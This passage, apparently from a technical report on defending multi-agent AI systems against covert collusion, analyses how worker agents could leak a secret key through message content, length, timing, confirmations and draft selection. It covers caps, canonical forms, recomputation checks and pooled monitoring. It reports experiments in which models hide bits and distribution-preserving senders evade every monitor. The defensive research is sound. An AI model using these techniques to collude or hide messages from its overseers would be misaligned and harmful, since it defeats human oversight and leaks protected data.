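| 17.2 (upper bound for free text) | 1 | 1 |

At the upper bound, any free-text message longer than seven tokens could hold the whole key. Length caps slow down senders who have to write like honest workers, but they give no guarantee for free text. Caps can also make honest work harder.

### Budgets for the whole group

Seven short reports would take a single worker seven rounds, but eight workers can send them in one. Any limit that applies to each agent separately has this weakness. At 4 hidden bits per report, a cap of eight reports per worker keeps every worker within the permitted leak of 32 bits, yet the eight together can deliver 256 bits, twice the length of the key. The budget has to cover the whole group:

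n₁b₁ + n₂b₂ + … ≤ L

where n is the number of messages each sender may send during the life of the secret, b is the most hidden bits that one of its messages can carry, and L is the number of bits that may leak to one collector. For the insurer this means eight reports in total, or one per worker.

The sum must include every sender that can reach the collector, directly or through a relay. If a worker can start new agents, they must share its allotment, and a restarted worker must not get a new one. Collectors that can pool what they receive count as one. The budget should also cover the whole time the secret is valid. If the budget resets every day but the key stays the same, a leak of 32 bits a day reveals the whole key in four days.

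The US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers neither required nor recommended adding up the rates of parallel channels, as Gligor (1993) notes in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, which does add them up. A computer with 50 channels of 0.09 bits per second each would have stayed below the lowest threshold on every channel, though together they could leak the archive key in under half a minute.

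A group budget can create a new channel if the agents share a common pool. One agent can use up the pool, and another learns this when the system refuses its next message. Gligor calls such signals resource-exhaustion channels and describes the remedy of dividing the resource in advance, so that each agent has a fixed allotment the others cannot use. This wastes some capacity, because a busy agent cannot use what an idle one leaves over.

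### The choices a limit leaves open

A sender under a strict cap can still choose among the permitted lengths and decide when to send. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) gives an early example of how this kind of remaining choice can leak data. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to keep the data from the program's owner. But the owner gets a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that even a suitably restricted bill would leak a few bits or tens of bits.

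A worker with a free choice among 20 lengths can convey log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits per report, even if the words convey no information. Sending or staying silent conveys up to one bit per slot, where a slot is a period in which the worker may send one report. Together, the two choices convey at most log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits per slot, because a silent worker cannot also choose a length. Adding the separate figures gives 5.3 bits, which is a safe upper bound. At 4.4 bits per slot, the eight workers can deliver the key in four rounds.

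Message timing also carries information, and a stricter rate limit can increase how much each message conveys. Suppose the payment agent can tell arrival times apart to the second. A worker that sends one report a minute, at a moment of its choice, has 60 options and conveys 5.9 bits per report through timing alone. With one report an hour, it has 3,600 options and conveys 11.8 bits, so leaking the key takes 11 reports over 11 hours instead of 22 reports over 22 minutes. Cutting the report rate by a factor of 60 therefore slows the leak by a factor of only 30.

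Length and timing are both familiar signals from computer networks. Dye (2011) studied packet length in *Bandwidth and Detection of Packet Length Covert Channels*, and Prendergast reviewed timing in *Covert Channels over Network Traffic*.

Lampson's remedy, called masking, takes the choice away from the sender. The customer calculates the bill in advance from published prices, and the program's owner can only accept or refuse the job. At the insurer, code outside the agents would have to set each report's length and sending time. Lampson warns that enforcing such rules may be inefficient, since the system may have to slow programs down or generate extra activity to hide what they are doing. A customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit the channel's capacity, which uses fewer resources.

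### Padding, fixed slots and dummy messages

Padding adds filler to a message until it reaches a standard size. The table assumes that honest reports are equally likely to have any length from 1 to 20 tokens and counts only the bits a worker can convey through length.

| Permitted sizes in tokens | Hidden bits per report | Reports for the key | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any from 1 to 20 | 4.3 | 30 | none |
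| 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 2 | 64 | 19% |
| 10 or 20 | 1 | 128 | 43% |
| 20 only | 0 | none get through | 90% |

Padding each message to one of four fixed sizes already removes more than half of the hidden signal and adds about a fifth more text. Code outside the agents must add the filler, and the filler must always be the same, because an agent that writes its own filler can hide more bits in it.

Padding hides a message's length only from someone who cannot read the message, such as an eavesdropper who sees encrypted traffic. The payment agent reads the reports, so it can see where the filler begins. If the collector is also the legitimate recipient, the content itself needs a fixed length, as on a form whose fields the worker must always fill in.

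Fixed sending slots limit what a worker can signal through timing. A worker hands in its report when the report is ready, and the system releases it at the next scheduled time. With ten-minute slots, a report waits five minutes on average if workers finish at random moments. The slots have to be long enough for slow honest workers, because a worker can also signal by missing a slot. If honest workers miss 1% of their slots and the system holds every worker to that rate, a worker can leak at most 0.08 bits per slot on average this way, and leaking the key takes about 1,600 slots. If the rate is 10%, the limit rises to 0.47 bits per slot and the key takes about 270 slots.

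Dummy messages can fill the empty slots, as in Chaum's mixes, so that an eavesdropper sees the same traffic all day. If workers have something to send in 40% of their slots, this multiplies the traffic by 2.5. But the payment agent has to recognise the dummies to avoid paying claims that do not exist, so it still learns which workers had nothing to send.

A default report closes this gap for assigned work. The system gives each worker a claim and expects one report per slot. If none arrives, it sends a standard form that refers the claim to a human. A worker can still trigger the default on purpose, but if this referral is already one of the form's 60 versions, the payment agent learns nothing that the worker could not have put on the form, and the limit stays at 5.9 bits per report.

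### Replies and the Pump

Confirmations of receipt can leak information too. Suppose the payment agent notifies the workers whenever a bank rejects a payment, and each worker confirms that it received the notice. The confirmation always has the same text, but the worker can choose when to send it.

Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, calculate what such a choice is worth. If a receiver can answer after either one or two milliseconds, it conveys 0.69 bits per millisecond. To see why, count the different sequences of answers that fill exactly t milliseconds. Each begins with a short answer or a long one, which leaves t − 1 or t − 2 milliseconds to fill:

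N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

The numbers that follow this rule are the Fibonacci numbers, so the number of possible messages eventually grows by a factor of about 1.618 every millisecond. The channel therefore carries log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per millisecond, and the archive key would leak in about 185 milliseconds.

Sending every confirmation after the same interval would stop this, but the interval would have to be long enough for the slowest case. The US Naval Research Laboratory built its Pump to avoid that slowdown. The device sits between a sender with low clearance and a receiver with high clearance, and it passes messages to the receiver but only confirmations back. In the insurer's example, the payment agent would be the low side and the worker the high side.

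The Pump stores each message and delivers it when the receiver is ready. It confirms each message to the sender after a random delay, whose mean is a moving average of the time the receiver has recently taken to accept messages. Confirmations therefore come faster when the receiver is fast, but none directly shows how long the receiver took to accept a particular message.

If the average covers the last 30 messages, a worker that delays one answer by 30 seconds moves the average by only one second, which the random scatter can easily hide. To move it by the full 30 seconds, the worker has to delay 30 answers in a row by 30 seconds each. This makes the channel much slower but does not close it, because the Pump is designed to follow the receiver's long-term speed.

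Kang and colleagues report that the basic Pump performs as well as an ordinary store-and-forward system without protection against leaks. *The Pump*, by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, likewise describes a design meant to limit the leak without reducing performance. The 1996 paper gives no throughput figures for its two prototypes, so it doesn't show how much the random delays slow messages in practice. It does report that one prototype was slow partly because it wrote every message to disk before confirming it, which took too long when the receiver was fast, and partly because it ran on a secure operating system with poor support for networking.

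The second prototype shows why it matters where a system controls timing. It adjusted the timing of confirmations from TCP, the protocol that delivers data between computers, rather than those from the receiving program. TCP can confirm data before the program has stored it safely, so the Pump might delete a message that the program then lost. The high side must also have no influence over confirmations at any other layer, or it can use those confirmations to signal.

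The Pump passes no data back, so it can't serve a program that needs a reply with content. Agents that ask each other questions would need a separate limit on the replies.

### Selective delays and noise

A delay barely slows honest users if it falls on events they seldom cause. Gligor recommends this for resource-exhaustion channels, where the system can delay error messages without slowing normal operations. Suppose a worker signals by locking or not locking a file that the payment agent tries to open once a second. Each attempt conveys one bit, so sending the key takes about two minutes. If the system delays every error message by 60 seconds, a successful attempt still takes one second but a failed one takes 61.

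With equal numbers of successes and failures, an attempt would take 31 seconds on average and sending the key would take 66 minutes. Clever senders will use failures less often. The rule for counting sequences then becomes N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 61), which gives 0.07 bits per second, enough to leak the key in about 30 minutes. Gligor warns that methods based on equal numbers of both signals can underestimate a channel's capacity when a delay affects only some signals.

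Another option is to add noise, for example by making the clock that programs can see slightly unreliable. According to Gligor, this method, called "fuzzy time", reduced one computer system's performance by only 5–6%. Extra processes that disturb the channel can remove up to about 75% of its capacity, but they also slow the system down. Even after a 75% reduction, senders need only four times as many uses of the channel to send the same payload. Lampson had already pointed out that a suitable code will get information through as long as the program has any effect on the system, however small.

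### Choosing a cap

In its criteria, the Defense Department classed channels above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and asked for the ability to audit channels that might exceed 0.1 bits per second. Gligor found no specific policy justifying the two lower figures. The archive key leaks in about two minutes at 1 bit per second, and in 21 minutes at 0.1.

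These thresholds suit agents even less, because agents send few messages but can hide several bits in each. If eight workers each send one report every ten minutes with 4 hidden bits, the channel carries 0.05 bits per second. That is half the lowest threshold, yet the payment agent has the key after 40 minutes. A rate is also a poor measure of a channel that works only once, for example through a single saved file. Gligor notes that such a channel still matters if it can carry a lot of data.

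A designer should therefore calculate the cap from the payload and the time for which it must stay secret:

1. Decide how many bits may leak and how long the rest must stay secret.
2. List every agent that can reach the collector, including through relays.
3. Find the most bits one message can carry through its content, length, timing and absence. Use an upper bound here, not the result of a recovery test.
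4. Divide the permitted leak by that figure and round down. The result is the number of messages that all the senders together may send in that time.
5. Compare this with the number that honest work requires. If it is too low, reduce the bits per message, replace the secret more often, or close the path.

Suppose the insurer handles 400 claims in an eight-hour day and uses the form with 60 versions. Fixed slots and default reports remove the other signals, so each report can carry 5.9 bits.

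| Payload | Permitted leak | Must stay secret for | Cap for all workers together | Honest reports in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit archive key | 32 bits | 8 hours | 5 | 400 |
| One-megabyte database | 1%, or 80,000 bits | 30 working days | about 13,500 | 12,000 |
| Yes-or-no diagnosis | less than 1 bit | permanently | 0 | any |

The same traffic is acceptable for the database but far too heavy for the key. The insurer would have to replace the key every six minutes to stay within five reports per key, so keeping it out of the workers' contexts is probably easier. The database figure also calls for caution, because 80,000 bits are 10,000 characters of text, and the workers would choose the most valuable ones.

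Once the limit is in place, the designer should measure the channel again. Gligor accepts estimates for the initial analysis, but says tests of the finished protection always require measurements. Gligor also advises making delays adjustable, so operators can see how much each delay slows the system and reset the delay when they move to faster hardware.

### Payloads of a few bits

A cap can only delay a payload of a few bits. The four bits that bidders need to rig an auction fit into one 20-token message, or into a single choice among 20 message lengths, so a limit of one message a day delays them by a day at most. That delay is enough only if the information loses its value in the meantime. An auctioneer, for example, could hold back all messages between bidders until every bid is in. A claimant's diagnosis doesn't lose its value this way, so a delay doesn't protect it.

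## Reducing messages to a canonical form

Length limits and fixed sending slots leave a worker free to choose its words. A canonical form removes that choice by giving each permitted meaning one fixed wording or code. A converter, which is an ordinary program outside the agents, reads each message, identifies which permitted meaning it expresses and delivers only the fixed version. The payment agent receives the same code whether a worker writes "recommend payment" or "please pay this claim".

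Network security has used this idea for decades. An active warden rewrites passing packets so that fields the sender could set freely take standard values. Fisk and colleagues described the practice in 2002, and *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) cites it as a precedent for cleaning the output of language models.

### From clean formatting to one code per meaning

Stripping the formatting achieves the least. A sender can hide bits in characters that do not show on screen. When Dimgba and Williams hid eight bits in each of 104 replies this way, a simple cleaning program removed every payload, but it had no effect on payloads hidden in word choice. Some scripts need invisible characters, so deleting them can damage legitimate text, and the deletion rules need testing on every language the system handles.

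Sorting the fields removes the choice of order. Suppose a report has six fields, such as the claim number, the date and the amount. A worker that can put them in any order has 720 options, enough to hide 9.5 bits. The converter also has to write each value in a fixed format. "1000", "1,000" and "1000.00" are the same amount, and a free choice among the three adds 1.6 bits.

A fixed schema lists the fields a message must contain and the values each field may take. It limits the channel only if every field has a short list of values. One optional remark of 20 tokens can carry up to 344 bits, more than twice the length of the archive key.

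The table applies these steps to the insurer's form with 60 versions. All the figures are calculated upper bounds.

| What the payment agent receives | What a worker can still choose | Most hidden bits per report | Reports for the 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text of 100 tokens, without invisible characters | All the wording | 1,720 | 1 |
| Form with a 20-token remark | The remark and 60 combinations | 350 | 1 |
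| Form with six fields in any order | The order and 60 combinations | 15.4 | 9 |
| Form in a fixed order | 60 combinations | 5.9 | 22 |
| Form in a fixed order, with one correct version per claim | Which reports to get wrong (1.4% of them), and how | 0.19 | about 680 |

Checking the answers as well as the format raises the number of reports from 22 to 680. If a claim file allows only one correct form, a worker can send hidden bits only by filling it in wrongly. The error rate and the formula behind the last row come from an experiment on incident routing.

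### The incident-routing experiment

Pandey and colleagues also tested a canonical form in the experiment where they had a small model hide one private bit in each of 8,192 messages. The experiment used 64 invented incident records, four for each of 16 routes. A route is a combination of one of four kinds of fault, such as a storage or network fault, and one of four severity levels. The four records on each route differ only in administrative details, such as the office and the shift that took the report. These details determine the private bit, which is 0 for two of the records and 1 for the other two, so knowing the route does not help in guessing the bit.

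The honest sender is a model that reads a record and writes three lines: the fault, the severity and a one-sentence summary. Its instructions forbid any mention of the administrative details. A fixed program ignores the summary and uses the fault and severity lines to pick the route. It rejects the message if either line is missing or invalid.

The leaking sender uses the same model and instructions but writes several drafts. A public rule assigns 0 or 1 to any text, and the sender chooses the first draft whose value equals the private bit. If none matches, it writes a spare draft and sends that, whatever its value. A draft matches about half the time, so one draft and a spare should deliver the bit in about three cases out of four. The measured rate was 74.41%, rising to 87.02% with two drafts before the spare, 96.51% with four and 100% with 16.

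The messages already followed a schema, but its one free-text line was enough to carry the bit. The leak was hard to see because the honest sender could have written any of the messages. Pandey and colleagues measured how well various monitors could tell the leaking sender from the honest one, using the AUC, which is the chance that a monitor ranks a random case from the leaking sender above a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

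| Monitor | Messages per decision | AUC against the sender that picks a matching draft | AUC against a sender that preserves the message distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and length | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Character patterns | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How improbable the text is | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Test built for this way of picking drafts | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Test built for this way of picking drafts | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
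| Public rule plus the true private bits | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The specialised test works because the honest model sometimes broke the ban on administrative details, stating at least one in 18.8% of its messages. For example, the evening shift occurs only in records whose private bit is 1. If a summary mentions that shift, the public rule gives the text the value 0 or 1 about equally often when the sender is honest, but almost always 1 when the sender picks its drafts. A single message is weak evidence, and in theory no monitor that sees only one can exceed an AUC of 0.671, but the evidence accumulates over 16 messages. With its alarm threshold set on honest messages, the test flagged 36 of 64 leaking groups and one of 64 honest groups.

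Pandey and colleagues prove that, for a balanced bit, the detectable change is proportional to how much the honest messages already reveal about the bit. Teaching honest workers to reveal less therefore makes this kind of leak harder to detect.

The sender in the last column removes the clue entirely by writing each draft from a randomly chosen record on the same route, so a mention of the evening shift is no longer evidence about the true record. The researchers added this sender after the main experiment, reusing the stored drafts. It delivered 97.72% of the private bits, routed 98.95% of incidents correctly and needed about two drafts per message. Every monitor without the true bits performed near chance.

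In the experiment, the private bit changed from record to record. A secret that stayed the same would be easier to catch. If a worker repeated one claimant's diagnosis in every message, the public rule would keep returning the same value, and a monitor that applies the rule would notice within a few messages.

### Why only a wrong route can leak

To put a message in canonical form, a converter reads the fault and the severity, discards everything else, and writes one of 16 fixed texts or the word REJECT. In all 57,344 comparisons, the receiving program made the same decision as before, mistakes included. The public rule recovered every bit before conversion and got 49.95% right afterward.

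Pandey and colleagues derive a limit on how accurately any collector could recover the private bit from the converted messages. When the sender picks the correct route, the converted message is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1, so only a wrong route or a rejection can depend on the bit. A collector that always received the correct route would be right exactly half the time, because that route contains no information about the bit. With the actual messages, the same collector can give a different answer only when the sender makes an error, which happened in 115 of 8,192 messages (1.40%). Its accuracy must therefore lie between 48.60% and 51.40%.

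In bits, the limit is twice the error rate, or 0.028 per message. At this error rate, a sender leaks the most by misrouting only when the private bit is, say, 1. That conveys about 0.014 bits, roughly half the limit. The limit applies to every method of hiding the bit, even if the sender and the collector share a secret key, so a sender can leak more only by misrouting more incidents.

If the bound held for every message, sending 128 bits would take about 4,600 messages. This calculation rests on several assumptions:

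- The error rate stays at 1.40%, so somebody has to check routes against the records.
- Each message leaks at most one private bit, which is a fresh coin flip given the route and everything sent before.
- Timing, order, silence and the choice of which incidents to report carry no information.
- The converter itself is honest.

The assumption of one fresh bit per message doesn't fit the archive key. A worker that knows the whole key can signal by which incidents it misroutes and also by where it sends them. For this case Pandey and colleagues give a more general limit on everything a converted message can reveal beyond the true route:

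h(ε) + ε × log₂(*K* − 1)

Here ε is the error rate, *K* is the number of possible messages, and h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) measures how much information the pattern of right and wrong routes can carry. The remaining term measures the information in the choice among wrong messages. With 17 possible messages and 1.40% errors, the sum is 0.163 bits per message. Sending the key then takes about 790 messages, of which only 11 need to be wrong. A designer protecting a key should plan with this lower count.

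The counts in the table follow from the two bounds.

| Share of wrong routes | Bits per message, one fresh bit at a time | Messages for 128 fresh bits | Bits per message, whole key known | Messages for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 64,000 | 0.015 | about 8,300 |
| 1.4% | 0.028 | about 4,600 | 0.163 | about 790 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 1,280 | 0.49 | about 260 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 640 | 0.87 | about 150 |

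Without a check on accuracy, a worker can hide 4.1 bits in each message by choosing freely from a list of 17, and can send the key in only 32 messages. Most of the protection therefore comes from accurate work, and a more accurate worker model makes the system safer as well as more useful.

Because the error rate is an average, it can stay low even when a worker leaks a one-bit secret. A worker could route 99 incidents correctly and deliberately misroute the hundredth to reveal a diagnosis. A collector that knows the correct route would recognize the signal. To protect such a fact, the insurer has to verify every report that could depend on it, not just a sample.

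The limit also holds only if each case has exactly one correct message, and claims are less clear-cut than the invented incidents. If two reason codes fit half of the claims equally well, a free choice between them adds half a bit per report, and the number of reports needed to leak the key falls from about 680 to about 190. A tie-breaking rule, such as always using the lowest-numbered code that fits, removes the choice. Estimates can also carry hidden bits. If any damage estimate from 4,500 to 5,500 dollars is defensible, an amount in whole dollars can carry about 10 bits, while rounding to the nearest 500 dollars leaves three possible amounts, or 1.6 bits.

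Canonical codes also make batch shuffling more effective.

### Why the converter should run on every message

For messages that have no fixed codes, a paraphraser serves as a rough converter. Because rewriting can damage honest messages, a designer may want to rewrite only those that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams tested this arrangement and found that it can remove nearly all of the protection that rewriting provides.

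The study used replies from two open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and versions of those replies with hidden payloads. One method hid about one bit in each token, and another hid one to four bits per reply in the choice between synonyms. The rewriter, a smaller model called Gemma-2-2B, was instructed to change the wording but keep the meaning and facts. The main comparison used 104 replies that could carry a payload under every method tested.

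| Out of 104 replies | Rewriter always on | After a sensitive detector | After a strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token payloads stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym payloads stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Clean replies altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter worked almost perfectly when it ran, but the strict detector, set to raise false alarms on about 1% of clean replies, almost never triggered it for synonyms. The detector's AUC was 0.90 overall but only 0.73 against synonyms alone, so a sender who knows about the detector would choose synonyms. In a smaller test with 48 replies, a simulated sender that changed methods after each failure delivered 19 bits in the last round, compared with 10 for a sender that never changed. The gain came from only six replies and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

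Adding randomness to the rewriter, an idea taken from network wardens that vary their rules to confuse senders, did not help. Of 312 randomised rewrites, 10 left the synonym payload intact, compared with one of 104 ordinary rewrites. Other kinds of variation might work better, but they cannot affect messages that the detector lets through.

These counts show whether the intended decoder recovered the whole payload. They do not give a value for b, because part of a payload may survive, and senders could add an error-correcting code or use another decoder.

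The comparison supports putting a converter or a rewriter on the message path, so that every message passes through it before reaching the recipient. There is no reason to wait for an alarm before converting coded messages, since conversion leaves every decision unchanged. If the converter cannot read a message, it should deliver a standard rejection and never the original text. Whether to rewrite free text is a harder decision, because doing it all the time changes every honest message. In the smaller test, rewritten clean replies averaged 0.96 out of 1 on an automatic score of similarity to the originals, but such a score can't confirm that every fact was preserved.

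### Recomputing a message from its seed

Cryptographic protocols have a similar problem. They often require participants to send random numbers, and a dishonest participant can choose these numbers to signal to an accomplice. In *Collusion-Free Protocols* (2005), Lepinski, Micali and shelat set out to design protocols whose messages dishonest participants cannot use to coordinate. The central idea is that each participant should have only one acceptable message at each step, which others can check. Their construction needed physical envelopes as well as cryptography.

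A similar check is possible for free text written by a language model. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a random number generated from a starting value called the seed then selects one. If the system sets and records the seed, anyone with the same model and prompt can repeat the calculation, and in principle only one reply is correct.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It assumes an attacker controls the server running the model and hides the weights in ordinary replies to users. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample of the replies. The sample must be unpredictable, because an attacker who could predict it could hide the weights in the unchecked replies.

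Recomputation is rarely exact because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of addition, so two tokens with almost equal scores can swap ranks. In the experiments, rounding left more than one possibility for about 2% of tokens. The verifying server therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly explain. If it would accept *A* different tokens at some position, an attacker can hide at most log₂ *A* bits there.

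Rinberg and colleagues tested the method with 500 chat prompts on open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest model, they estimate that less than 0.5% of the information gets through. This would slow an attacker by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. They report a false-positive rate below 1% in one part of the paper and of 0.01% in another.

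For a rough theoretical estimate, the paper treats 2% of tokens as free choices between two options. That gives 0.02 bits per token, or 2 bits in a 100-token report, so sending the archive key would take 64 reports instead of one. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts that leave many more tokens open. As a remedy, they suggest having the server settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

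Small secrets can still leak. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one token that differed from the recomputed one, so an alarm triggered by any mismatch would be useless. Their method compares the scores of the competing tokens, because rounding rarely explains a mismatch when the scores are clearly different. It also combines evidence from many replies and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, provided honest traffic stays similar to the traffic used to set it up.

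An attacker without access to the seed hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. The method caught this attacker in every simulated run, typically after 6 to 14 replies. That is soon enough to prevent the theft of a large model, but it might not protect a 128-bit key, which such a channel could deliver in two to six replies at the average lengths implied by the paper's figures. In the same test, the alarm rule of Rinberg and colleagues never caught this attacker and flagged nearly every honest run, although they had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.

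An attacker that knows the seed can limit its changes to tokens that are nearly tied, where honest mismatches also occur. On Qwen3-32B, the method detected a channel carrying 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected a channel carrying 0.030 bits per token within 250 replies. At that rate, a 100-token report carries 3 bits, and sending the key takes 43 reports. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such slow channels may be tolerable for bulk theft of weights but not for small secrets.

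The check can catch a sender that writes 16 drafts and picks one, provided the system fixes one seed per message and the worker can't request 16 replies and choose which to forward. But it can't catch a model that learned a code in training, because the trusted server would produce the same coded text from the same prompt and seed, and the check would pass. Rinberg and colleagues exclude leaks that are part of the model's intended behaviour for this reason. A canonical form removes hidden wording in both cases.

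### Where no finite list of meanings exists

Canonical codes work when the designer can list the permitted meanings in advance, as with routes, approvals, votes, status reports and prices on a fixed scale. They do not work for explanations of unusual claims, negotiations or research summaries, and the bound from Pandey and colleagues does not cover recipients that need free text.

Program code is hard to standardise fully even though it follows strict rules. A formatter can standardise the spacing, the order of some parts and the names of variables, but many different programs still do the same job. No general method can decide whether two programs always give the same result, so a converter can't reduce all equivalent programs to one standard version.

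Sometimes only some of a message's recipients need its free text. In the routing experiment, the program that picked the route never used the summary. A company could send the route to that program and the summary to the people who repair the fault, as long as the summary can't get back to the other agents. The insurer could give the payment agent only the form and store the worker's explanation where human reviewers can read it.

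Unusual cases need a code of their own, such as the form's standard referral to a human. Only the designer should be able to add codes to the list, because a worker that can define new ones can use the definitions to write free text again.

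## Monitoring the pooled logs of all agents

Some recipients need free text, so workers can still hide bits in it. Monitoring the pooled logs doesn't block those bits, but it is useful if it flags the channel before the collector has the whole payload.

### How evidence adds up

Suppose honest workers write "recommend payment" in half of their approvals and "please pay this claim" in the other half, while colluding workers use the first wording 55% of the time. One report tells a monitor almost nothing. Relative entropy measures how little. For each possible message, divide its probability in honest reports by its probability in doctored ones, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over honest reports:

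D = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.55) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.45) ≈ 0.005

D is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. If the colluding workers used the first wording 90% of the time, D would be 0.51, about a hundred times as large.

Ghanem proves a limit that applies to every monitor that sees only the logs:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(D / 2)

Any monitor flags some set of messages. The probability that a doctored message falls in that set exceeds the probability for an honest one by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. In the example it is 55% − 50%, or 0.05. Pinsker's inequality, a general result, bounds this distance by √(D / 2), which here is also 0.05. A monitor that flags 1% of honest reports therefore catches at most 6% of doctored ones.

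Relative entropy is useful because it adds up over independent messages. For 100 reports, D is 0.5, and the maximum gap between a monitor's detection rate and its false-positive rate rises to 0.5. Actual monitors achieve a smaller gap. The best test in this example counts how often each wording occurs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its calculated chance of catching the colluding workers is about 9% after 100 reports, 80% after 1,000 and 95% after 1,600.

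Evidence also adds up across workers. If eight workers share the 100 reports equally, each log contains 12 or 13 of them, and a monitor that tests one log gains at most 0.18. Pooling the eight logs raises that limit back to 0.5.

### The square-root law

Colluding workers can respond by hiding less in each message. In the example, raising the first wording from 55% to 60% doubles the departure from honest behaviour but raises D from 0.005 to 0.020, four times as much. For small departures, evidence generally grows with the square of the departure. Suppose it also grows with the square of b, the number of hidden bits per message, so that each message adds c × b² for some constant c. A payload of B bits spread evenly over N messages puts B / N bits in each, and the total evidence is

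N × c × (B / N)² = c × B² / N

To keep this total constant, the senders must increase N with the square of the payload, so a payload four times as long needs 16 times as many messages. This is Andrew Ker's square-root law for batch steganography, the practice of spreading a payload over many files. Equivalently, four times as much cover material carries only twice as many hidden bits at the same risk, as *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) explains.

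The table assumes that hiding one bit in a message leaves evidence of 0.005.

| Most a monitor can gain over its false-positive rate | Messages for the 128-bit key | Messages for a 512-bit payload |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 164 | 2,622 |
| 0.1 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| 0.05 | 16,384 | 262,144 |

Without a monitor, senders could transmit the key in 128 messages of one bit each. When a monitor is present, senders who accept only a small risk of detection need many times more messages. A cap on the number of messages forces them to put more bits in each one, which raises that risk.

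The constant c is the weak point of this calculation, because the law gives only proportions. El-Arsh and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the payload for images and similar media, and it is far below what practical hiding methods use. They attribute the gap to their assumption of the best possible detector, which may not have been built yet. The insurer's monitor will probably be worse than that detector too, so senders may need fewer messages than the table suggests.

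The square-root law also has exceptions. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, point out that in some models of steganography the payload can grow in direct proportion to the cover material. They also prove two results for a monitor that receives a noisier copy of the signal than the receiver does. If everyone knows the exact noise levels, the square-root law holds. If they know only the range, the payload can grow in proportion to the number of transmissions, because the monitor can't tell a hidden signal from slightly more noise. The insurer could have the same problem if honest workers may use a wording anywhere between 45% and 55% of the time. A sender that stays inside this range looks honest in a simple count, however long the log is.

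### When pooling gains nothing

Under Cachin's definition, steganography is perfect when the relative entropy between honest and doctored messages is zero. The total stays zero however many messages the log contains, so a longer log doesn't help, and the monitor flags colluders and honest agents at the same rate. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, cite 2022 work by Schroeder de Witt and others as showing that such messages are possible in theory.

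Perfect hiding requires the sender to match the cover distribution exactly. Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural photographs, but a language model computes its own distribution when it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perfect hiding is therefore easier for agents than for people who use images. In the incident-routing experiment, every monitor that lacked the true bits already performed near chance against the sender that preserved the message distribution.

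A designer who fears this kind of sender has to restrict how it can word its messages or look for evidence outside the text. The agents' timing, actions or internal states may still reveal them. Senders that hide each message perfectly can also make a mistake across messages, for example by sending surplus shares that depend on one another.

### What pooled detection achieves on images

Researchers have studied pooled detection in images for longer than in agents' messages. Wu (2019), in *Steganographer Identification*, explains that testing files one at a time works badly when many people each send many files, because the false alarms make the guilty person hard to tell from the innocent. If the insurer's monitor flags 1% of honest reports, it produces about four false alarms a day from 400 reports, and a worker with one doctored report doesn't stand out. The methods Wu reviews instead treat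 all of a person's files as one set and look for the person whose set differs most from the others. This works only if most of the people are honest, since none of the eight workers would be an outlier if they all colluded in the same way.

Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019), in *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, tested how the way senders spread a payload affects detection. They hid payloads in bags of 2 to 200 greyscale photographs, at an average of 0.1 bits per image coefficient, or about 26,000 bits per photograph. They compared six strategies:

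- filling as few images as possible
- using half of the images
- spreading the payload evenly
- treating the whole bag as one large image
- giving each image the same amount of distortion
- giving each image the same statistical detectability

A detector scored each image, and a second program combined the scores for each bag of images. When the second program knew the sender's strategy, it made almost no errors on bags of ten or more images if the sender filled only a few images or used half of them. The equal-detectability strategy was the hardest to catch, but its error rate was also close to zero at 100 images. This fits the square-root law, under which a payload stays hidden only if it grows no faster than the square root of the number of images. Here the total payload grew in proportion to the number of images.

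The program did nearly as well without information about which strategy was used. Trained on all six strategies, it had an average error rate about 0.8 percentage points higher than with that information, and about 2 points lower than taking the mean or the maximum score. Zakaria and colleagues did not test any strategy missing from the training data, and they assumed that the hiding method and average payload were known. These error rates apply to photographs and do not show how many agent messages a monitor would need.

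### Detectors built for AI agents

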